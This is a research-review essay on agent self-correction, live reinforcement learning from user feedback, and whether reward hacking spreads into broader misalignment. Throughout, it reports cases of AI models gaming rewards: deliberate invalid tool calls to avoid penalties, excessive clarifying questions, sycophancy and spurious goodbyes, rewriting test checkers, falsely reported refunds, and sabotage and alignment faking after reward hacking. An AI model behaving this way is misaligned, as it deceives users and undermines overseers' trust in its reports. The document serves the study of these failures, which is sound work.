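Many mistakes produce no error. For example, an agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a success message. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 such mistakes from agents' own work and had 12 models continue from just after them. The models corrected about 2% of the mistakes, whether they had no help, were told that an earlier action was wrong, or were told which action it was. Instructions for repairing the mistake raised this to 11%.

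The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21% of the mistakes unaided and 43% with instructions. In 16% of cases unaided and 27% with instructions, it also finished the task properly and, where there was a user, reported the mistake. Some of the mistakes were impossible to fix, and most runs continued from another model's mistake, so these rates don't show how often an agent corrects its own habits. But they suggest that a vague complaint often won't be enough to get an agent to correct a mistake.

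Real programmers usually have to complain before a coding agent fixes a problem. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 problems that developers objected to. Only 1,504 were visibly resolved in the conversation. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 3% it corrected itself. Self-correction was more common for malformed commands and similar errors, at about 20%, probably because the computer reports them immediately.

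The 3% underestimates self-correction in general because it leaves out most cases where an agent fixes a mistake before anybody objects. Problem rates in the next session are more relevant to whether a correction lasts. After a session with a problem, the next session in the same project had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without. Difficult projects and demanding developers could produce the same pattern, but we would also expect it if corrections were lost when the conversation ended.

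Automatic reminders can replace some of the complaints. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that watches coding agents and inserts advice when one goes wrong. In 14% of sampled runs, agents had repeatedly failed to use a tool correctly. After a single piece of advice, they stopped making the mistake in 91.6% of cases. That figure excludes conversations that needed more advice, where the recovery rate was about 80%. A language model judged recovery from only the next 15 steps.

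Switching models didn't eliminate tool failures, which occurred in 11.0% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.1% with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. A new release removes a habit only if something in its training discourages that habit.

### From complaints to new weights

Users supply plenty of material for such training. In *SWE-chat* (2026), one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used, the most common type of user meticulously corrected the agent's work. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to learn from corrections without ratings. The method compares the model's original reply with what the model would have written after seeing the user's next message, then trains the model towards the second. Training this way on WildChat conversations improved models' scores on standard tests of instruction following.

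Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, goes further and retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses as often as every five hours. It first trains Composer in simulated coding environments, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as closely matching the real product, including a copy of the company's servers. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in a March 2026 post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. Better simulated users might narrow the gap between training and real use, but Cursor wanted to avoid the errors that come from simulating users altogether.

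Each round of live training has five steps:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Turn the users' responses into rewards.
3. Adjust the weights.
4. Test the new version for signs that it has become worse.
5. If it passes, release it and start again.

Speed matters because users' responses reflect the version they used, and may be a poor guide to the current one after several updates. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an account of how Cursor trained its autocomplete system in the same way, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that most other companies release new models only every few months.

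Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. Live training increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Replies also arrived 10.3% faster, which could explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction. Cursor was reporting on its own product and didn't give margins of error or the number of users. It also didn't report whether any habit from simulated training became rarer.

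### Two exploits that live training taught

The first exploit involved invalid tool calls. Cursor had been discarding any example in which Composer made one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and Composer succeeds at a hard task only 20% of the time. An honest attempt averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A deliberately invalid call removes the example from the data, so Composer avoids the penalty. Composer learned to make such calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

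Discarded examples can't directly teach a model anything, so the model probably learned to make broken calls from the examples that remained. Training made ordinary attempts at hard tasks less likely because they scored badly, and broken calls were among the few alternatives it never discouraged.

Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. The penalty has to be large enough, though. In the invented example, a broken call would still be better than an honest attempt at a penalty of −0.5, but not at −1.

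In the second exploit, which looked more like good behavior, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but the reward didn't account for the user's time, so it never discouraged further questions. Without a change, the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize that share, but hasn't published the new formula.

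Both behaviors came from the way Cursor converted people's responses into a score. They aren't simulator exploits, because the users and tools were real. Replacing a simulated user with a real one removes one source of error but leaves others. The earlier dialogue system that learned from telephone callers had a related problem, because callers often reported success when the system had failed.

### When users reward the wrong thing

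Composer's exploits helped it avoid negative feedback, but other models have learned to attract positive feedback, which is harder to recognize as a problem because users seem happy.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in 1,000. They first trained a separate model to predict hearts. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. None of those versions had been optimized for hearts, so this ranking test can't rule out exploits.

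The researchers then trained three versions with different weights on predicted hearts, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

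People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving. In one published conversation, it kept saying goodbye while the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The chatbot learned to ask too few questions because of what its score counted, which was also why Composer had learned to ask too many.

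The version with the worst habit did best on the live test's main measure. Per million replies, it received about 280 more hearts and used the word "bye" in about 21,000 more replies. The chatbot's tone also became warmer, so the study can't show how many of the extra hearts came from goodbyes. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Han and colleagues recommend a lower weight on hearts, and found no repetitive goodbyes when the weight was 0.1. But replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled, so the lower weight reduced the habit without removing it.

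A more serious case occurred in April 2025, when an update that reached all of ChatGPT's users made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

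OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. The model did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. Thumbs ratings were used in both training and the A/B test, so replies that won approval for the wrong reason could be rewarded in training and then count in the model's favor in the test.

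OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough in early usage, including user feedback, to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Wider use therefore helped expose the problem within days, even though the ratings had helped cause it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

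This is good evidence that live users' approval can fail to reveal a harmful habit, but weaker evidence that it created one. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, the update contained several changes, and the company didn't publish a comparison with a version that lacked only the new ratings.

### Are exploits harder to get away with?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but argue that exploits are harder to get away with because real users are trying to get something done and will object. Each attempt therefore works like a bug report, whereas a model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score.

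Cursor's own examples only partly support this. Users who got a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor discarded those examples, so their annoyance couldn't affect the training. Cursor caught the excessive questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and doesn't mention complaints. Developers can also catch exploits in simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file, and Cursor's monitoring tools detected this with no users involved.

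The argument also depends on a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves, that the reward captures what users want. For a single habit, the condition can be written as

change in reward = b − d · c

where b is the extra approval the habit earns, c is the reward lost if the user objects, and d is the probability that the user notices the problem and reacts in time for the developers to record it. Live training discourages the habit only if d · c is larger than b.

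Suppose a coding agent falsely says it has tested its work, with b = 0.2 and c = 1. If half of users soon find that the code doesn't run, the change is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and training discourages the false claim. If the fault is subtle and only 5% find it in time, the change is 0.2 − 0.05 = +0.15, and training encourages the same false claim.

The same reasoning suggests what live training would do to some of the other habits discussed so far. These are inferences, not measurements.

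| Habit | What the user notices | Likely effect of live training |
|---|---|---|
| Importing a package that doesn't exist | An error within seconds | Discourages it |
| Asking needless questions | A delay | Discourages it only if the score counts the delay |
| Flattering the user | A pleasant reply | Encourages it |
| Writing code that fails a month later | Nothing at first | Has little effect, or encourages it if the code looks good |
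| Reporting a refund that was never issued | Good news, until the money fails to arrive | Encourages it if the score comes from the conversation |

Cursor's argument therefore holds best for exploits that are visible and quickly harm the user. It fails for exploits that users enjoy, because users reward them. It also fails when the harm is delayed, because the reward comes first, and when the exploit is hidden, because users don't know to object.

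Better measurements can move some habits into the first group. GitHub first optimized its Copilot coding assistant for how often programmers accepted its suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favor many short, simple suggestions, so the company began to measure how much of the accepted code programmers kept. Cursor's measure of lasting edits has the same advantage. But code can also stay in a project because nobody has found its faults yet.

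Longer tasks will make live feedback rarer. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of an edit, and Cursor expects future agents to work for several hours before anyone checks the result. Jackson and colleagues think the rarer feedback will be clearer, because users will judge finished work. That should help with obvious faults in the result, but it makes small bad habits harder to correct. If an agent calls a nonexistent tool once among hundreds of valid calls and still finishes the job, the mistake hardly affects the final score.

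For Composer 2.5, Cursor dealt with such mistakes by inserting a hint, for example a list of the available tools, at the point where the model went wrong. It then trained the model to respond without the hint as it would have with it. This changes the weights and targets one specific mistake, but a person or program has to spot the mistake first.

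## Does learning to game a training environment spread to other behavior?

Models that learn to game one training task often game similar tasks too. It is less certain whether they also misbehave in ways that have nothing to do with a score. Some experiments found a clear increase in such behavior, one found an inconsistent increase, and one found almost no increase. Nearly all the evidence comes from coding tasks with faulty tests, so applying it to agents trained with simulated customers or tools requires extra assumptions.

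The table shows three degrees of spread to other behavior. The coding agent has learned to disable tests instead of solving the problem, and the customer-service agent has learned to report refunds it never issued.

| Spread | Coding agent | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| The same trick in a new setting | Disables the tests in another project | Reports false refunds to real customers |
| Other kinds of gaming | Copies the expected answers from the tests | Marks open complaints as resolved |
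| Misconduct unrelated to scoring | Undermines a system that monitors it | Helps a customer commit fraud |

When a simulator exploit persists with real users, the agent is repeating the same trick in a new setting. A developer who counts only that trick would miss the other two.

### From one task to another

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task that makes cheating easy to measure. A model has to combine several numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks the answer. The model can edit both files, so it can solve the problem, change the target or make the checker accept anything. Training rewards every answer the checker passes, while the researchers separately verify the arithmetic.

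When trained only with reinforcement learning on this task, two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers then had the other models first imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% happened to cheat. After the same reinforcement learning, two of these models cheated more than 96% of the time.

The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model judged to be cheating rose from 3% to 38%. Qwen had cheated on the arithmetic task by rewriting the checker, but on HumanEval it typically copied expected answers from the visible tests. It had evidently learned something broader than one trick, although both methods are ways to cheat on a coding test.

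A model can also keep its knowledge of a test's gaps after it stops exploiting them. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with incomplete tests, without telling them about the gaps. At several points in training, they asked the models whether a given solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how they might get past the tests. The models' answers improved before they began to cheat often.

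When the researchers closed some gaps in the tests, the model switched to exploiting the remaining ones. Rewarding only correct solutions suppressed the cheating, but the model could still describe the gaps, and it quickly resumed cheating when the researchers brought back the incomplete tests. Training on live users might likewise suppress a simulator exploit without removing what the agent learned about the simulator.

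The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as highly generalizable, but the behavior spreads unevenly. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The training raised its cheating rate from 3% to 38% on new coding problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that an honest solution would fail. The rate rose only slightly on written tasks, but the model had already gamed those often, which left less room for an increase.

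In the same study, researchers tried to prevent the problem by first teaching some copies of the model a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. These copies still learned to cheat in code, even when training continued to reward them for following the rules. But they gamed the written tasks less than the original model did.

The written tasks come from *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025), in which models imitated an assistant that exploits how its answers are graded. In one task, the grade for a thank-you note depends on how many phrases like "grateful" it contains. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models also gamed unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones, and some became misaligned in other ways. Many of the examples had nothing to do with computers, which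 makes the study more relevant to conversation than most. But the models imitated examples selected to show gaming, so the study doesn't show how often reinforcement learning would teach it.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) provides the most direct figures on whether gaming spreads between coding and conversation. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%. But the researchers trained this model specifically to find weaknesses in a scoring model, so an agent that comes across an exploit during ordinary training might change less.

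### Misconduct unrelated to scoring

The strongest evidence of wider misconduct comes from an Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told a model about three ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending the program before the tests run, either through invented documents added to its training text or through its instructions. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic used for its real products, and it learned to cheat.

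The model also began to misbehave when there was no test to pass. It cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged code for safety work and pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, which means broad misconduct that develops from training on a narrow bad habit. Yudelson and Ivanov describe the effect as strong and consistent across the study's tests.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary safety training, based on chat-like conversations, eliminated misconduct in chat tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent. For example, if cheating had raised misconduct in such a test from 0% to 20%, safety training could have left it at 14%. A developer who tested only conversations would have missed the remaining misconduct.

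Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The third, known as inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misconduct by 75% to 90%, which would leave a rate of 2% to 5% in the example above.

Anthropic's models and production environments aren't public, so other researchers have tried to reproduce the result with open models. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, and Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, gave models information about ways to game their training environments. Yudelson and Ivanov, like Beigi and colleagues, let models find these on their own.

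| Study | Models | Information about tricks | Misconduct unrelated to scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's | Yes | Strong and consistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Clear increase |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Yes | Some, mostly in two tests |
| Beigi and colleagues | Seven open models | No | Rose with knowledge of the tests' gaps |
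| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b | No | Almost none |

Jose and Stastny had the best evidence that cheating itself caused the increase in misconduct. Misconduct didn't increase in training runs where the model never learned to cheat, and it didn't increase much when the researchers repaired the environment so that cheating was impossible.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, got most of their models to cheat but saw much less misconduct than Anthropic had. No model's average misconduct rate across their tests exceeded about 15%. One model acted against a colleague in 65% of runs of a single test but misbehaved in at most 6% of runs of any other test. Telling another misaligned model that it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than telling it to behave ethically did, although the samples were small. Low rates in such tests might therefore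 be partly due to the models' awareness of being tested.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models on many kinds of exploitable coding tasks. One of them, GPT-OSS-120b, replaced the program that ran its tests with a dummy that always reported success. After training, both models cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, including some that had nothing to do with coding, but they often tried one exploit and then gave up. On the misconduct tests from the Anthropic study, both scored close to zero, about the same as before training.

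The disagreement may arise because telling a model about "reward hacking" beforehand leads it to treat separate tricks as signs of a single bad character. But Beigi and colleagues trained models without this information, and the models' misconduct elsewhere still rose over training as they learned more about the tests' gaps. Something else that changed during training could explain this correlation.

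The variety of tricks could also matter, but researchers disagree about how. Golechha and colleagues expected more varied tricks to produce more misconduct, because a model that can't just memorize a few might learn a general drive to seek reward. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied tricks and found less misconduct. They think their models learned a set of tricks instead of a general disposition. Both models did become broadly misaligned when trained to imitate bad examples.

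The published results may make wider misconduct look more common than it is, because researchers have more reason to publish a dramatic effect than a null result. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post recalled several earlier attempts to produce such misconduct through reinforcement learning that failed and were never published, though this is only an anecdote.

### Why permission to cheat changes the result

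Inoculation prompting can prevent wider misconduct without preventing the cheating. Jose and Stastny told their model, "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." It still learned to cheat, but it scored about the same on misconduct as models that never cheated.

The usual explanation is that models learn from human text to associate cheating with bad character. If a model cheats without permission, training reinforces the behavior of an assistant that breaks rules, and this may carry over to other situations. The same action counts as following instructions when the model has permission.

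Jose and Stastny tested the role of such associations by creating a new one. They trained a model on documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, and then trained it to cheat. Afterwards, it gave more consequence-based answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone. How a habit changes a model's other behavior seems to depend partly on what the model associates with that habit.

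Breaking an existing association between reward hacking and misconduct proved harder. The researchers trained another model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as helpful and acceptable. The model agreed with this view when questioned, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than cheating models trained without the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misconduct scores in separate runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

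The evidence for inoculation prompting is also mixed. In two of their tests, Golechha and colleagues saw the most misconduct with prompts of this kind. When a reader asked about this, one of the researchers agreed that the low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to draw conclusions.

Even when inoculation works in ordinary tests, misconduct can return when the training instructions reappear. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with instructions that made this acceptable. The model behaved normally without those instructions, but when they were included, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. This happened even though the model had learned from its own answers, as models do in reinforcement learning. The rate was 21.6% when it had learned from another model's answers.

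Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar weakness. When a fifth of the training examples contained insecure code, GPT-4o rarely gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked it to format them like code. These experiments used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and most of the examples showed behavior worse than cheating on a test.

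If simulator exploits follow the same pattern, deployment is a likely place for the misconduct to return, because a customer-service agent's instructions, tools and conversations at work usually resemble its training much more than a general safety test does.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless habit from training to real users. The models had started to use goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, and the habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

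At the time, ChatGPT offered several optional personalities, including a playful one called Nerdy. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The training reward for the Nerdy personality favored creature metaphors. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problems.

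This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet as training continued, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. The absolute increases could still differ greatly. If mentions became five times as common in both cases, they might rise from 100 to 500 per 100,000 responses with the instructions, but only from 1 to 5 without them.

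Reusing the model's answers as training data probably spread the habit further. A rewarded answer that mentioned a goblin could become a training example, making goblins more likely in later answers. OpenAI found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI used the instructions in its coding product to tell the model to avoid mentioning goblins.

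The earlier section on fabricated tool results set out four requirements for blaming training, and this case meets three of them. OpenAI identified the faulty reward, saw the habit increase during training and found it in production. It didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without that reward. The account is still more complete than the one for calculator hacking, where OpenAI hasn't described the flaw.

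The goblins are an example of the same trick in a new setting. They don't show that a model became dishonest or learned to game anything else. But the case suggests that an exploit could persist after developers fix the simulator. If they repair a simulated customer but train the next agent on old transcripts, that agent could learn the exploit by imitation. *Countdown-Code* shows how few bad examples this may take. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the 1.2% of examples that contained cheating, the model most prone to cheating hardly ever cheated during the same reinforcement learning.

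Rewarding a habit in only one setting also does nothing to discourage it elsewhere. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded a model for answering forbidden requests disguised as mathematics and penalized it for answering them in plain language. The model learned to answer the disguised requests but answered hardly any more of the plain ones than before. Developers may be able to contain a habit by penalizing it in other settings, but only if they know about it.

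### Simulated users and tools

None of these experiments tested whether exploiting a flawed simulated user or tool leads to wider misconduct. In most of them, the model exploited a scoring flaw to pass a coding test. The results apply to an agent that pressures customers or invents successful tool calls only if several assumptions hold.

*The model has to associate the habit with wrongdoing.* People commonly describe rigging a test as cheating, but asking a customer to reconsider is an ordinary sales technique. An agent that learns to ask three times might become pushier in other conversations without becoming more willing to lie or sabotage anything. If the explanation based on associations is right, pressuring someone who is clearly distressed would be more likely to spread.

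*For the behavior to spread, the model has to have evidence that it is doing something wrong.* Suppose a simulated refund tool always returns "success," even when the refund fails. An agent that passes this message on is reporting what it saw, and has no reason to learn dishonesty from it. If the tool returns an error and the agent still reports a refund because the simulated customer can't see the error, that is much closer to rigging a test. The chatbot that learned to report failed bookings as successful was in the second position.

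*Training has to reinforce the habit strongly enough.* In the experiment by Jose and Stastny, the cheating models ended up cheating almost every time. A habit that is rewarded with only a few simulated customers may have less effect on the rest of the model's behavior. The manipulative chatbot described earlier, which targeted only a few users, showed no change on standard tests, but those tests may have lacked the cues that triggered the manipulation.

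*The misconduct has to occur outside staged tests.* Researchers measured wider misconduct in invented scenarios, usually with another language model as the judge. These scenarios show what a model may do, but not how often a deployed agent would do it to real customers.

Many simulator exploits are also likely to stay narrow. If the agent that Zeng and colleagues trained learned to exploit one simulated customer's phrasing, that skill was useless once another model played the customer. Learning which wording gets a hint from a particular model also gives an agent little reason to deceive people.

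A narrow exploit can harm users even if it doesn't spread to other behavior. *MIMESIS* notes that higher rewards don't guarantee that an agent's behavior benefits users, especially in persuasion tasks, where the agent's goal may conflict with their interests. For example, an agent that learns only to press customers too hard can harm those customers even if it is honest about everything else.
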